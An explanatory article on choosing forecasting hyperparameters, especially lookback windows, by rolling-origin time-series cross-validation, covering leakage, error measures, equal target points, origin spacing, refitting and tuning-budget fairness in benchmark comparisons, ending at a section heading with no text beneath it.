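# Choosing hyperparameters for forecasting models by time-series cross-validation, and the fairness of tuning budgets across methods

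## What has to be chosen before a forecasting model is trained?

Time-series forecasting means predicting future values of a quantity, such as electricity demand, river levels or retail sales, from its past values. A forecasting model computes its predictions from recent values using internal numbers called parameters, which a training algorithm adjusts until the predictions fit the historical record. Settings that must be chosen before training starts, such as how far back the model's inputs go or how heavily training penalises large parameters, are called hyperparameters. Practitioners mostly choose them by training the model under several settings, scoring each version on later data left out of training, and keeping the version with the lowest error. This search is called tuning, and when the scoring starts from several successive dates, it is called time-series cross-validation or rolling-origin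 validation. Most published comparisons of forecasting methods use some search of this kind, and the methods differ both in how much tuning they need and in how much they received.

Suppose a grid operator has two years of hourly electricity demand and wants a forecast every midnight for each hour of the coming day. The history length is 17,520 values, and the horizon, the number of steps to forecast, is 24. If the operator gives the model the last week of demand as input each time, the lookback window is 168 hours. The history length depends on the available data and the horizon depends on the task, but the operator has to choose the lookback window, so it is a hyperparameter.

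The simplest model for this job predicts each of the 24 hours as a weighted sum of the 168 inputs plus a constant:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}$$

A linear model that predicts the next 24 hours from the previous 168 has 24 × 168 + 24 = 4,056 parameters. *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026), a survey of small forecasting models, describes how researchers get training examples from one long series by sliding a window along it. Each position of the window gives one example, with 168 hours as input and the next 24 as the target. Two years of hourly data yield 17,329 examples, but neighbouring ones share 191 of their 192 values and so carry almost the same information.

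### The main families of models

Autoregression is one of the oldest approaches. It predicts the next value as a constant plus a weighted sum of the last *p* values, as statsmodels' *Autoregressions*, a guide to a Python statistics library, sets out:

$$\hat{y}_t = c + \sum_{i=1}^{p} w_i\,y_{t-i}$$

Here $\hat{y}_t$ is the forecast, and training fits the constant $c$ and the weights $w_i$. To forecast 24 hours ahead, the forecaster feeds each prediction back into the model as if it were an observed value. Exponential smoothing averages all past values, with weights that shrink by a constant factor at each step back. With a smoothing parameter of 0.2, the latest value gets weight 0.2, the one before it 0.16, and the one before that 0.128. Fuller versions also track a trend and a seasonal pattern in the same way.

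Linear regression on past values is the 4,056-parameter model above. It resembles autoregression but predicts all 24 hours at once, so errors in the forecasts for earlier hours do not affect the forecasts for later ones.

Tree ensembles combine many decision trees. A tree sorts an input window by yes-or-no tests, such as whether demand 24 hours ago exceeded some threshold, and predicts the average outcome of the training examples that reached the same branch. A random forest averages the predictions of trees grown separately, while gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier trees.

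Recurrent networks process the input one step at a time and update an internal state, a list of numbers that summarises the input so far. Reservoir computers do the same, but their internal connections are random and fixed. Training them is very fast because it only fits a linear readout from the state to the forecast.

Transformers cut the window into pieces and compute how much each piece should contribute to the representation of every other piece. They are large compared with linear models. Ait Yahia and colleagues count 6.9 million parameters in the transformer PatchTST, under a common library's default settings, and 9,312 in the plain linear map when both use 96 steps to forecast the next 96.

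Pretrained forecasters, most of them transformers, have been trained on many other series and can forecast a new one without further training. The user still chooses a model size and an input length, up to a limit. According to *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026), release versions of recent models keep only the latest 2,048 to 32,768 steps of a longer input. With a limit of 2,048 steps, the grid operator's model could use about 85 days of hourly data.

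| Family | What training fits | Main hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | Weights on past values | Number of past values *p* |
| Exponential smoothing | Smoothing parameters, starting values | Which components to include, season length |
| Linear regression on past values | One weight per input and output step | Lookback window, penalty on large weights |
| Tree ensembles | Tests and branch averages | Lookback window, number and depth of trees, learning rate (boosting only) |
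| Recurrent networks | All connection weights | Lookback window, state size, layers, learning rate, training length |
| Reservoir computers | Readout weights only | Reservoir size, strength of internal connections, input scaling, readout penalty |
| Transformers | All network weights | Lookback window, piece length, width, layers, learning rate, dropout |
| Pretrained forecasters | Nothing, unless the user trains them further | Model size, input length, whether and how to train further |

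The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment during training. In boosting, it is the share of each new tree's correction that the model keeps. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network to discourage memorising. The number of hyperparameters has little to do with the number of parameters. For example, a reservoir computer trains few weights, but its accuracy can depend heavily on several settings that training does not adjust.

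### Training, validation and test data

Choosing hyperparameters by training error would not work. A linear model with a two-week lookback can always match a one-week model on the same training examples by giving the extra week zero weight, and it will nearly always do slightly better by fitting noise. Selection on training error would therefore favour the longest window available, whether or not it improved the forecasts.

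So forecasters divide the series into three consecutive stretches. On the standard electricity benchmark the split is 70, 10 and 20 percent, which would give the grid operator 12,264 hours of training data, 1,752 of validation data and 3,504 of test data. Forecasters fit the parameters on the training data and use the validation data to choose the hyperparameters, including when to stop training a neural network. They use the test data only for the final score, because the chosen hyperparameters did best on the validation data partly by luck.

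In most of machine learning, people shuffle the examples before dividing them. With a time series this puts later data into training and earlier data into validation. Yohou's *Model Selection*, a page of documentation for a Python forecasting library, gives the case of a model that trains on Tuesday's value and then has to predict Monday's. Overlapping windows make things worse. If one of the grid operator's examples goes to validation and its neighbour goes to training, 23 of the 24 values to be predicted are already in the training data. A model that memorises will score well and then fail on a day that has not happened yet. (Shuffling the order of the examples within the training data is harmless.)

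Future information can also leak into a model through preprocessing. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) demonstrated this in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* using a random walk, a series whose steps are pure chance, so no forecast can beat repeating the last value. That forecast had a root mean squared error of 3.46. They then built a model on a decomposition of the series into slow and fast components. When they decomposed the whole series before splitting it, the model's error was 3.12, apparently better than the theoretical best. When they instead redid the decomposition at each forecast date with only the data up to then, the error was 5.65. To avoid such leakage, benchmark studies rescale a series with the mean and standard deviation of its training part alone.

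The rule against shuffling has an exception for purely autoregressive models on stationary series (series whose statistical behaviour does not change over time). Hewamalage and colleagues cite work showing that random splits are valid in this case, provided the model captures enough of the pattern that its errors are uncorrelated. They recommend random splits mainly for series too short to divide by date. The exception does not fit two years of hourly demand, which is long enough to divide by date and drifts over time.

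### Measures of error

Write $y_t$ for the true value, $\hat{y}_t$ for the forecast and $n$ for the number of forecast values. The two commonest measures are the mean squared error and the mean absolute error:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(y_t-\hat{y}_t)^2 \qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}|y_t-\hat{y}_t|$$

Mean absolute error (MAE) and mean squared error (MSE) can rank settings differently. Suppose one lookback window gives errors of 10, 10, 10 and 50 megawatts, and another gives 25 every time. The first has the lower MAE (20 against 25) and the second has the lower MSE (625 against 700). The forecast that minimises expected squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes, and the one that minimises expected absolute error is the median. Hewamalage and colleagues object to comparisons scored by MAE in which only the proposed method was trained to minimise absolute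 error, because the other methods were then trained for a different target.

Both measures depend on the units, so neither can be averaged sensibly over a city and a village. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error divides each error by the size of the values involved:

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{200\,|y_t-\hat{y}_t|}{|y_t|+|\hat{y}_t|}$$

It runs from 0 to 200 and becomes erratic when the true value and the forecast are both near zero. Some versions omit the absolute values in the denominator, and those can even turn negative, as Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, pointed out. Their alternative was the mean absolute scaled error, which divides the MAE by the average error of a naive forecast over the $T$ points of the training data:

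$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-m}|}$$

In the original version of MASE, $m=1$ and the naive forecast repeats the previous value. With $m=24$, it repeats the value from the same hour of the day before. A MASE of 2 means that the model's errors are about twice the naive forecast's errors on the training data. With $m=1$, that is not necessarily a poor score for a day-ahead forecast, because the naive forecast predicts only one hour ahead. With $m=24$, the naive forecast predicts a day ahead, as the grid operator must, so a score above 1 is a bad sign.

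### How long should the lookback window be?

A lookback window can be too short to contain the pattern that matters. Electricity demand has a weekly cycle, but a model that forecasts a Monday from the preceding 96 hours has data only from Thursday to Sunday, with no earlier Monday. Ait Yahia and colleagues reproduce results for SparseTSF, a forecaster with fewer than 1,000 parameters, on hourly consumption data from 321 electricity customers. Its MSE, computed on rescaled data and averaged over four horizons, was 0.222 with a lookback of 96 hours, 0.183 with 192 and 0.163 with 720. About two thirds of the improvement came between 96 and 192 hours, when the window first covers a full week.

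However, a longer window can add parameters to the model and leaves fewer examples to train it on. If the grid operator's linear model took a year of input instead of a week, its parameters would rise from 4,056 to 210,264, while the training examples would fall from 12,073 to 3,481. The model would then have more weights for each predicted hour than examples to fit them. Even the count of 3,481 overstates how much data the long window leaves, because the examples overlap heavily. *Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the number of effectively independent examples is roughly proportional to the length of the training data divided by the lookback. For the grid operator, that ratio is 73 with a one-week window and 1.4 with a one-year window.

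Their theory turns this into a formula. Let $d$ be the number of independent ways in which the input window can vary, which grows roughly in proportion to the lookback. Let $D$ be the amount of training data and $N$ a measure of model size. When data are fairly plentiful and noise is the main obstacle to learning, the part of the error that depends on the lookback is approximately

$$\frac{a}{d^{\,\alpha-1}} + b\,\frac{N d}{D}$$

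where $a$ and $b$ are constants and $\alpha$, which is greater than 1, describes how quickly additional input stops being informative. The first term is the information missing from a short window and the second is the difficulty of learning from a long one. The sum is smallest when $d$ is proportional to $(D/N)^{1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha$ at 1.5, for instance, doubling the training data would lengthen the best window by about 60 percent. The derivation needs strong assumptions, but the experiments bear out its main prediction: at each amount of training data there was a best lookback, and it grew as data were added. It also varied enormously between series. For a linear model it was under 30 steps on daily exchange rates and over 300 on hourly readings from an electricity transformer, even though the transformer model had far less training data.

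Old data may also be out of date. *LETS Forecast* (2025) reports that its model's error on three benchmarks fell until the lookback reached about 512 steps and then rose. It attributes the rise to a shift in the data, because the longer windows included patterns that no longer held. This explanation is plausible, but the same curve would appear if the extra inputs were harder to fit, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two.

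Pretrained forecasters can partly test whether longer inputs raise error by making models harder to fit, because they fit no new weights when the input gets longer. On energy data, *FETS Benchmark* (2026) found that the error of two such models fell as the input grew, then levelled off at around 2,000 steps (about three weeks of quarter-hourly readings) without rising again. This suggests that difficulty of fitting causes much of the harm longer inputs do to other models. Rare events can justify much longer inputs. When *Time Flies When You Parallelise* tested forecasts of household electricity use across a scheduled power cut, models with their usual input limits did worse than unlimited versions if the previous cut lay outside the limit.

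### What a ranking of methods compares

The best lookback thus depends on the series, the amount of data and the model. *Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need* (2025) illustrates how this can distort comparisons, using a series that repeats exactly every 100 steps. With a lookback of 100, a linear model forecasts the series perfectly by copying the value from 100 steps earlier. With a lookback of 3, a non-linear model may well beat it. If so, an experimenter who tested both models only at a lookback of 3 would report that the non-linear one is superior, although the result holds only for that lookback.

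The same goes for every hyperparameter in the table above. A study tests only one version of a transformer or a linear regression, the one that did best on validation data among the settings tried. If researchers tried 200 settings for their own method but took the older methods' settings from earlier papers, part of any gap in the final scores comes from the search. This can happen without any intent to favour a method. *Model validation*, a set of online course notes, warns that people who compare many models rarely give each one the tuning it would need in real use. A ranking of forecasting methods therefore also measures how well each one was tuned.

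## How does rolling-origin validation pick a lookback window?

Rolling-origin validation tests each candidate lookback on forecasts that someone could have made at several past dates. The forecaster cuts the series off at one of these dates, trains the model on what came before, forecasts what came next, and then does the same at the other dates. The lookback with the lowest average error wins. In full, the procedure is:

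1. Set the test data aside. In the remaining data, choose several forecast origins, and draw up a list of candidate lookbacks.
2. Take one candidate and one origin, and fit the model on data up to that origin only.
3. Forecast the next $H$ steps, where $H$ is the horizon, and compute the error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every combination of candidate and origin.
5. Average each candidate's errors over the origins, and keep the candidate with the lowest average.
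6. Refit the model with that lookback on all the data before the test period.
7. Score the refitted model once on the test data.

Write $t_1,\dots,t_K$ for the origins, $\hat{y}^{(L)}_{t+h\mid t}$ for the forecast that a model with lookback $L$ makes at origin $t$ for $h$ steps ahead, and $\ell$ for the error on a single value, such as the squared error. Steps 3 to 5 are then

$$E_k(L)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\ell\!\left(y_{t_k+h},\,\hat{y}^{(L)}_{t_k+h\mid t_k}\right),\qquad L^{*}=\arg\min_{L}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}E_k(L)$$

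If the grid operator compares lookbacks of one day, one week and two weeks at four origins, the search takes 12 fits, and the final model takes one more.

*Rolling Origin* (Svetunkov, 2025), a guide to an R package, gives an example with 25 observations, a horizon of three and eight origins. The first origin is observation 15, with forecasts for observations 16 to 18, and the last is observation 22, with forecasts for 23 to 25. This yields eight errors at each of the three steps ahead. If data are scarce, the origins can instead run from 17 to 24, which gives the first fit two more observations. But the last two forecasts then extend past the end of the series, leaving eight errors at one step ahead, seven at two and six at three. An average over all of them therefore gives slightly more weight to the easier short-range forecasts.

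Hewamalage and colleagues trace an early description of rolling-origin validation to Armstrong and Grohman in 1972. In *Sliding simulation* (1990), Spyros Makridakis proposed choosing a forecasting method separately for each step ahead, based on errors on data left out of fitting. On 111 series from a forecasting competition, this approach beat the competition's best method by a large margin. *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy* (Tashman, 2000), the usual reference today, set out the design choices systematically. For individual series, Tashman recommended rolling origins, refitting at each one, and more than one test period.

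### One table of errors, three answers

Suppose a forecaster tries lookbacks of 12, 24 and 48 steps at four origins and gets these invented errors:

| Lookback | Origin 1 | Origin 2 | Origin 3 | Origin 4 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 12 | 11 | 14 | 11.75 | 11.5 |
| 24 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 11 | 10 |
| 48 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 20 | 11.5 | 9 |

The standard procedure is to choose the lookback with the lowest mean, which is 24. A forecaster who used only the most recent origin would pick 12, and one who compared medians would pick 48. All three lookbacks did worse at the fourth origin, and the longest window worsened most. Which one to use depends on how often the conditions at that origin will return.

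Let $p$ be the share of future forecasts made under conditions like those at origin 4, with the rest resembling the first three origins. The expected errors are then about $11+3p$ for a lookback of 12, $9.67+5.33p$ for 24 and $8.67+11.33p$ for 48. A lookback of 48 is best if $p$ is below about $1/6$, 24 is best between about $1/6$ and $4/7$, and 12 is best above about $4/7$.

Using the mean sets $p$ to one in four, because one of the four origins happened to be bad. Using the last origin alone sets it to one, which would be right if, say, a large factory had closed and demand had changed for good. The median ignores how bad the worst origin was. That is reasonable if the fourth origin fell on a one-off event, or if a very large error does little more harm than a moderate one. For a grid operator, a very large error probably does much more harm.

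Yohou's scoring functions can weight recent errors more heavily, with a half-life that the user sets. If the weight halves with each origin further back, origin 4 gets 53 percent of the total, and lookback 24 still has the lowest weighted average error, but only narrowly, at 12.60 against 12.67 for the runner-up. Yohou also lets users pick the simplest setting whose score is within one standard deviation of the best. The four errors for lookback 24 have a standard deviation of about 2.3, so all three candidates qualify and the rule picks 12, the shortest.

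Hewamalage and colleagues advise validating at the end of the series when the data are changing gradually, because the latest points may already reflect the change. No choice of origins can prepare a model for an abrupt break that comes after all the available data. They also point out that outlying errors show up in a mean but not in a median. With so few origins, the forecaster should look at the individual errors and find out what happened at the fourth origin before relying on either summary.

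### Every lookback needs the same target points

The table compares the three lookbacks fairly only if they are tested on the same values at each origin. This condition is easy to violate because a longer window needs more data before the first forecast.

*Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Transformer for Coherent Emergency Department Forecasting* (2026) has a validation period of 140 days and takes both inputs and targets from inside it. With 42 days of input and a 28-day horizon, that leaves 140 − 42 − 28 + 1 = 71 examples, and the first day to be forecast is day 43. This does no harm in a study with a single lookback, but in a comparison of lookbacks, a 14-day window would get 99 examples with forecasts starting on day 15, while an 84-day window would get 29 with forecasts starting on day 85. Suppose every lookback had errors of 20 on the first 84 days and 10 on the rest. The 84-day window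 would have an average error of 10 and the 14-day window would have one well above 10, even though both forecast equally well on any given day.

The skipped points can be the hardest ones. *Enhancing OHLC Data with Timing Features* (2025) describes this problem with one-minute stock prices. A model that needs the previous *M* minutes of trading cannot forecast the first *M* minutes of the day, when the market is often most volatile. So a longer lookback can lower the measured error just by leaving more of those minutes out of the evaluation.

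The solution is to let the inputs extend back into the training period and require only the targets to stay inside the validation period. *MixBench-TS* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, labels each example by its last observed step $t$. The inputs run from $t-L+1$ to $t$ and the targets from $t+1$ to $t+H$, and only the targets must stay within one period. *LagNet* (2026) gets the same result by adding the last $L$ observations of the preceding part to the start of the validation and test data. This causes no leakage, because a hospital forecasting on the first day of the validation period would already have the data from earlier days. With this arrangement, the 140 days give 113 examples for every lookback. *Hopformer* (2026) defines its validation and test periods by the dates of the targets, so its scored points don't depend on the lookback length either. At the start of a series there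 is no earlier data, so the longest candidate lookback has to set the earliest origin for all candidates.

Econometricians face the same problem when they choose how many past values, or lags, to include in an autoregression. They often use information criteria, which score a model by its fit to the training data plus a penalty for each parameter. *A Note on the Selection of Time Series Models* (Ng and Perron, 2005) found in simulations that the most precise choices came from methods that held the number of observations fixed across models, and showed theoretically that valid comparisons require this. In statsmodels, a user comparing models with one lag and three lags can hold back the first three observations from both. Information criteria need equal training samples because they score the training fit, but rolling-origin validation scores forecasts of later data. A short window can therefore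 keep the few extra training examples that its length allows, as it would in real use.

Benchmark code can also change which points are scored. Neural networks process examples in batches, and some benchmark code discarded the last batch if it was incomplete. Shi and colleagues turned this setting off because it makes the measured error depend on the batch size. With 113 examples, batches of 32 would lose the last 17 and batches of 64 would lose the last 49. If long lookbacks need smaller batches to fit in memory, discarding the last batch means that different lookbacks are again scored on different points.

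### Choosing the origins

The validation forecasts should resemble the forecasts the model will make in use, starting with the horizon. Hewamalage and colleagues note that short-term fluctuations may dominate a forecast one step ahead and be irrelevant 400 steps ahead, where trend and season matter most. The grid operator might find that a few hours of input are enough to predict the next hour, but that result would be a poor guide to the window needed to forecast a whole day. *Greykite* (2022), which describes LinkedIn's forecasting library, recommends making each validation stretch as long as the intended horizon. Benchmarks that test several horizons can use one lookback for all of them or tune one for each, which multiplies the number of searches.

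The step between origins should match how often decisions are made. *Model validation* gives the example of a grocery manager who orders stock every Wednesday for the week starting on Friday. The manager has no use for a Tuesday-to-Monday forecast, so the origins should move a week at a time. For a hurricane forecaster who issues a five-day forecast every day, the origins should move one day at a time, even though the forecast periods then overlap. The grid operator forecasts at midnight, so a step of 24 hours fits.

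If the step is shorter than the horizon, forecasts from neighbouring origins share target values, so ten overlapping forecasts provide less evidence than ten separate ones. However, overlap tests more combinations of days within a single forecast. Without overlap, one forecast might end on day 15 and the next begin on day 16. No forecast would then cover both days, and validation may miss a difficult turn between them. *It's TIME* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting models, avoids overlap by setting the step equal to the horizon $H$, so a period of $T$ points gives $\lfloor T/H\rfloor$ forecasts.

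The number of origins needed depends on the periods they cover. *Greykite* recommends that, for data more frequent than daily with a short horizon, the validation periods together cover at least a month. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, used a full year of evaluation so that no season would dominate. If the grid operator spaced four origins 91 days apart, they would span the seasons but all fall on the same day of the week, because 91 is a multiple of seven. The chosen lookback might then work well on Mondays but badly on Saturdays. Spacing the origins 92 days apart would put them on four different days of the week.

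Some designs also leave a gap between the last observation used and the first period forecast, partly because data can arrive late. If meter readings take a day to reach the operator, a forecast made at midnight cannot use the last 24 hours of readings, so the validation forecasts must not use them either. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a next-day model that uses summaries of the whole current day, so it cannot run before midnight. If its users work from nine to five, they first see the forecast the next morning, which makes it in effect a same-day forecast.

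Another reason to leave a gap is that engineered inputs and targets can span a boundary. *MarathonTS* (2026), a benchmark for generators of synthetic series, leaves 168 hours between neighbouring parts of its data. This matches the longest input lag and the longest target in its prediction tasks, so nothing in a test example reaches into the training period. An ordinary forecasting model whose data arrive on time doesn't need a gap, as long as every training target lies at or before the origin. Adding one would only withhold the most recent training data.

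### How much history each fit uses

At each new origin, the forecaster can train on all the data so far (an expanding window) or on a fixed length of recent data (a sliding window). This training window is separate from the lookback. For example, the grid operator could train on one year of data with a lookback of one week. *Greykite* advises choosing whichever window is closer to how the model will run in use, and prefers expanding windows if speed does not matter and more history improves accuracy.

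The choice of lookback window matters more for some model families than for others. Exponential smoothing already gives old values little weight, so dropping them changes little. Linear regression gives every training example equal weight, so old examples can make its forecasts worse if the series has changed. *Model validation* notes that analysts of daily share prices commonly use about a year of returns. Validating their models with more than ten years of training data would test a setup that nobody would use in practice.

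With expanding windows, the early origins favour lookbacks that are too short for the final model, because they have the least training data and the best lookback grows with the amount of data. Sliding windows avoid this if the final model trains on the same fixed length, but they discard old data that might have helped. For a short series, Hewamalage and colleagues suggest starting with an expanding window and switching to a sliding one once enough data have built up.

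### Refitting at each origin, or fitting once

Step 2 of the procedure fits a new model at every origin, which Tashman calls recalibration. An alternative that takes less computation, which he calls updating, fits each candidate once, before the first origin, and then only feeds it new inputs. If the grid operator trains a linear model in January and only updates it, the model will still receive last week's demand as input in March, but it will use its January parameters.

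How often the model is retrained during validation varies by field and by software. Hewamalage and colleagues report that users of exponential smoothing and similar statistical models normally refit at every origin, while users of machine learning mostly update and retrain now and then. Nixtla, which publishes the NeuralForecast library, warns that its cross-validation function trains once by default, whereas other libraries typically retrain for each window. Two people can therefore both report "time-series cross-validation" after following different procedures. *NeuralProphet* (2021), which describes another forecasting library, criticizes the term for this reason. Its evaluation uses an outer loop that retrains the model on successively longer histories and an inner loop that moves the origin one step at a time without retraining.

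Zanotti measured how much accuracy forecasting models lose when they are retrained less often. He trained ten models on two retail datasets, daily sales at Walmart and weekly sales by online sellers, and tried ten schedules, from weekly retraining to no retraining for a year. Even with no retraining, the error of most models rose by less than 5 percent. On the weekly data, some of the less frequent schedules had lower error than weekly retraining. Monthly retraining often cut computing time by about 75 percent, and no retraining cut it by about 90 percent, although the reduction was much smaller for neural networks on the daily data.

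Those results support fitting once if the series is stable, and Zanotti attributes them partly to the stable demand in both datasets. They do not show whether fitting once would pick the same lookback, because Zanotti kept the hyperparameters fixed throughout. Fitting once could pick a different lookback in two ways.

Without refitting, the later origins also test how well each model keeps its accuracy over time. An operator who will retrain every month has no reason to reject a lookback because its model became less accurate after six months without retraining. Neural networks also vary with their random starting values. Refitting at four origins averages over four training runs, while fitting once makes the results at every origin depend on the same run. If that run was lucky, the lookback will look good at all four origins, and adding more origins will not correct for this.

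### The 70/10/20 split as a rolling evaluation

Most research on long-horizon neural forecasting uses the split into 70, 10 and 20 percent described earlier. As Ait Yahia and colleagues describe, the standard code moves the window along one step at a time and forecasts from a new origin at each position. The split is therefore a rolling-origin evaluation with a step of one and no refitting, although it looks like a single cut.

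For the grid operator, the 1,752 hours of validation data contain 1,752 − 24 + 1 = 1,729 origins, all of which use parameters fitted to the first 12,264 hours. That is many more than the four origins in the worked example, but the forecasts overlap heavily and the targets cover only 73 days. If the two years of data begin on 1 January, those days run from late May to early August of the second year, and the test data cover the rest of that year. The operator would then choose a lookback on summer demand and test it on autumn and early winter demand. The last test forecast would use parameters fitted to data that ended seven months earlier.

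These benchmarks usually skip step 6 too. *LagNet* takes the version of the network with the lowest validation error and evaluates it once on the test data, without refitting. *Hopformer* also does not refit on the combined training and validation data. Yohou's search does refit the winner on all the data it received. If the grid operator skipped the refit, the final model would not be fitted to the newest eighth of the data available before the test period.

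There is a practical reason not to retrain a neural network on the validation data, because those data can then no longer be used to decide when to stop training. *MarathonTS* uses the last tenth of the training period for that decision and keeps the validation data for evaluation.

### One lookback for each series, or one for all

A retailer with thousands of series to forecast could choose a lookback separately for each product, or average the errors over all products and choose a single lookback. Separate choices can suit each product, but each is based on little evidence. In a Nixtla tutorial, for example, the best of three neural networks for each series is the one with the lowest error over three non-overlapping 48-hour validation windows, a total of six days. A pooled choice is based on far more forecasts but ignores differences between products.

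Leites, Cerqueira and Soares (2024), in *Lag Selection for Univariate Time Series Forecasting using Deep Learning*, examined the pooled version. They trained one type of neural network on each of three collections of monthly series, 2,411 series in all, with every lookback from 1 to 120 months. They validated on the last 18 months before the test period, or the last 8 for the collection with the shortest series, so each series had one origin. For each collection, they then chose the lookback with the lowest average error and, separately, the one with the best average rank, which depends only on the order of the lookbacks on each series.

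| Collection | Lookback by average error | Lookback by average rank | Test sMAPE of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3 | 17 | 63 | 13.88 and 13.99 |
| Tourism | 43 | 43 | 18.24 (same choice) |
| M1 | 66 | 58 | 14.21 and 14.06 |

On M3, the two rules chose windows that differed by almost four years, but their test errors were nearly the same. Very short windows did badly on all three collections and very long ones did worse on two, but between those extremes the lookback made little difference. When many settings are about equally good, the search can choose one far from the best with little loss of accuracy, so the exact value it returns means little.

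The best lookback also varied widely from series to series. But this kind of neural network has a fixed input length, so giving each series its own lookback would mean training several networks and choosing among them.

Average rank behaves much like the median in the worked example, because a very large error counts the same as any other last place. Ranking the three lookbacks at each of the four invented origins gives lookback 12 an average rank of 2.5, lookback 24 an average of 2 and lookback 48 an average of 1.5, so average rank also selects the longest window.

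### What the search costs

If every origin has its own fit, the number of fits is

$$\text{methods}\times\text{series}\times\text{lookbacks}\times\text{origins}$$

Large benchmarks often use a single validation origin because each additional origin repeats the whole search. For example, a benchmark with 24 methods, 135 systems (each with its own series) and five candidate lookbacks needs 24 × 135 × 5 = 16,200 fits with one origin and 64,800 with four. At ten minutes per fit on one machine, the search takes about 113 days with one origin and 450 days with four. The final refits add 3,240 fits in either case. A second hyperparameter with five values would multiply the search by five, to 81,000 fits with one origin and 324,000 with four.

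Retraining multiplies computing costs for businesses in the same way. Using a rate of $3.50 per machine-hour, Zanotti estimated the computing cost of a year of forecasts for a retailer about the size of Walmart. With daily data, retraining every week would cost roughly $750,000 on average, compared with about $250,000 for training only once.

Fitting each model once and scoring it at four origins would keep the benchmark at 16,200 fits, and the extra forecasts would usually take far less compute than training. This would protect the choice of window against one unusual stretch of data, but not against a lucky training run. The training data would also have to end before the first origin, so each model would train on less data than in a search that used only the last origin.

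## How often does validation pick the right setting?

Forecasters use validation errors both to estimate a model's future errors and to choose among candidate settings. A validation scheme can be good for one purpose and bad for the other. Suppose that a model will have errors of 10, 11 and 12 next year with three different lookback windows. Validation errors of 13, 14 and 15 would be too high by 3 each, but would still lead the forecaster to choose the best window. If the validation errors were 10.6, 10.4 and 12.1, each would be within 0.6 of next year's error, but the forecaster would choose the second window instead of the first.

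Bias and bad luck therefore do not harm selection if they affect every candidate's error equally. For example, if a cold spell during validation adds 5 to every error, the ranking does not change. They can harm selection when they lower one candidate's error more than another's.

Researchers have compared many ways of dividing a series for validation. These are the main ones:

| Scheme | How it divides the data |
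|---|---|
| Single holdout | Train on an early stretch, score on the rest |
| Repeated holdout | Pick several dates at random; at each, train on the stretch before and score on the stretch after |
| Growing blocks | Cut the series into blocks; score each block with a model trained on all earlier blocks |
| Sliding blocks | The same, but train only on the block just before |
| K-fold | Shuffle the examples into K groups; score each group with a model trained on the others |
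| Blocked K-fold | The same without shuffling, so that each group is a continuous stretch |

Repeated holdout, growing blocks and sliding blocks are all forms of rolling-origin validation. In both kinds of K-fold, some of the training data comes from after the values being scored.

### Estimating the error of one model

Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, tested how accurately 11 validation schemes estimate a model's error on later data. They took 62 real series, recorded half-hourly, hourly or daily, and trained a rule-based regression model to predict the next value. They estimated the model's error under each scheme using the first 70 percent of each series, then retrained the model on all of that data and measured its error on the remaining 30 percent.

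On the 31 stationary series, ordinary K-fold had the best average rank, followed by repeated holdout. On the 31 non-stationary series, K-fold was among the worst, and the two holdout schemes were best. K-fold and its variants tended to underestimate the error on later data, while the time-ordered schemes tended to overestimate it. The results were similar with a random forest or a penalised linear regression. K-fold is therefore a poor choice for a forecaster who has to promise a certain accuracy on a non-stationary series.

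### Choosing among 50 models

In *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021) tested how well ten validation schemes select a model. They used 3,111 series, including 2,937 daily series from the M4 forecasting competition. The 50 candidates for each series were different settings of 11 learning algorithms, such as random forests, gradient boosting and small neural networks. They used each scheme to choose a candidate on the first 70 percent of the series, then compared its one-step error on the last 30 percent with that of the candidate that did best there.

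The schemes found the best candidate on only 7 to 10 percent of the series, against 2 percent for a random choice. However, the wrong choices cost little. The table gives the median increase in error over the best candidate, in percent, when the scheme averages errors over its splits:

| Scheme | All series | Under 1,000 values | Over 1,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing blocks | 0.28 | 1.39 | 0.24 |
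| Blocked K-fold | 0.29 | 1.34 | 0.25 |
| K-fold | 0.32 | 1.30 | 0.29 |
| Sliding blocks | 0.34 | 1.70 | 0.28 |
| Repeated holdout | 0.35 | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| Single holdout | 0.58 | 2.25 | 0.51 |

The low hit rate makes validation look worse than it is, because luck partly determines which candidate comes first on the test data. If ten of the 50 candidates are about equally good, even a forecaster who knew each one's true expected error would usually fail to pick the one that had the lowest test error. The loss is the more useful measure, although it depends on the candidates, and a median hides the large losses that every scheme had on some series.

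Single holdout had about twice the loss of the best schemes. Of the schemes compared, it is the closest to the 70/10/20 split used in long-horizon benchmarks. Using ten splits instead of one roughly halved the median loss but required up to ten times as many fits. Among the schemes with several splits, the choice hardly mattered on long series, but sliding blocks did poorly on short ones, probably because each model trained on only a tenth of the available data.

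Cerqueira and colleagues also tried growing blocks without the earliest splits, whose training data may be too short to represent the series. They report that this helped on short series. The loss fell from 1.44 to 1.30 percent when they compared candidates by average rank over the splits, but was 1.39 percent either way when they compared them by average error. On long series, dropping the early splits made the choice slightly worse.

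K-fold can estimate error poorly and still do well at selection. In the group's earlier work on 174 of these series, it was the worst scheme for estimating error, but for selection it came within 0.04 percentage points of the best.

The experiment did not test the choice of lookback (the number of past values the model uses), because a separate method fixed it for each series beforehand. Leites and colleagues' results on monthly series suggest that a wrong lookback, too, often reduces accuracy only slightly.

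### Why shuffling can be valid

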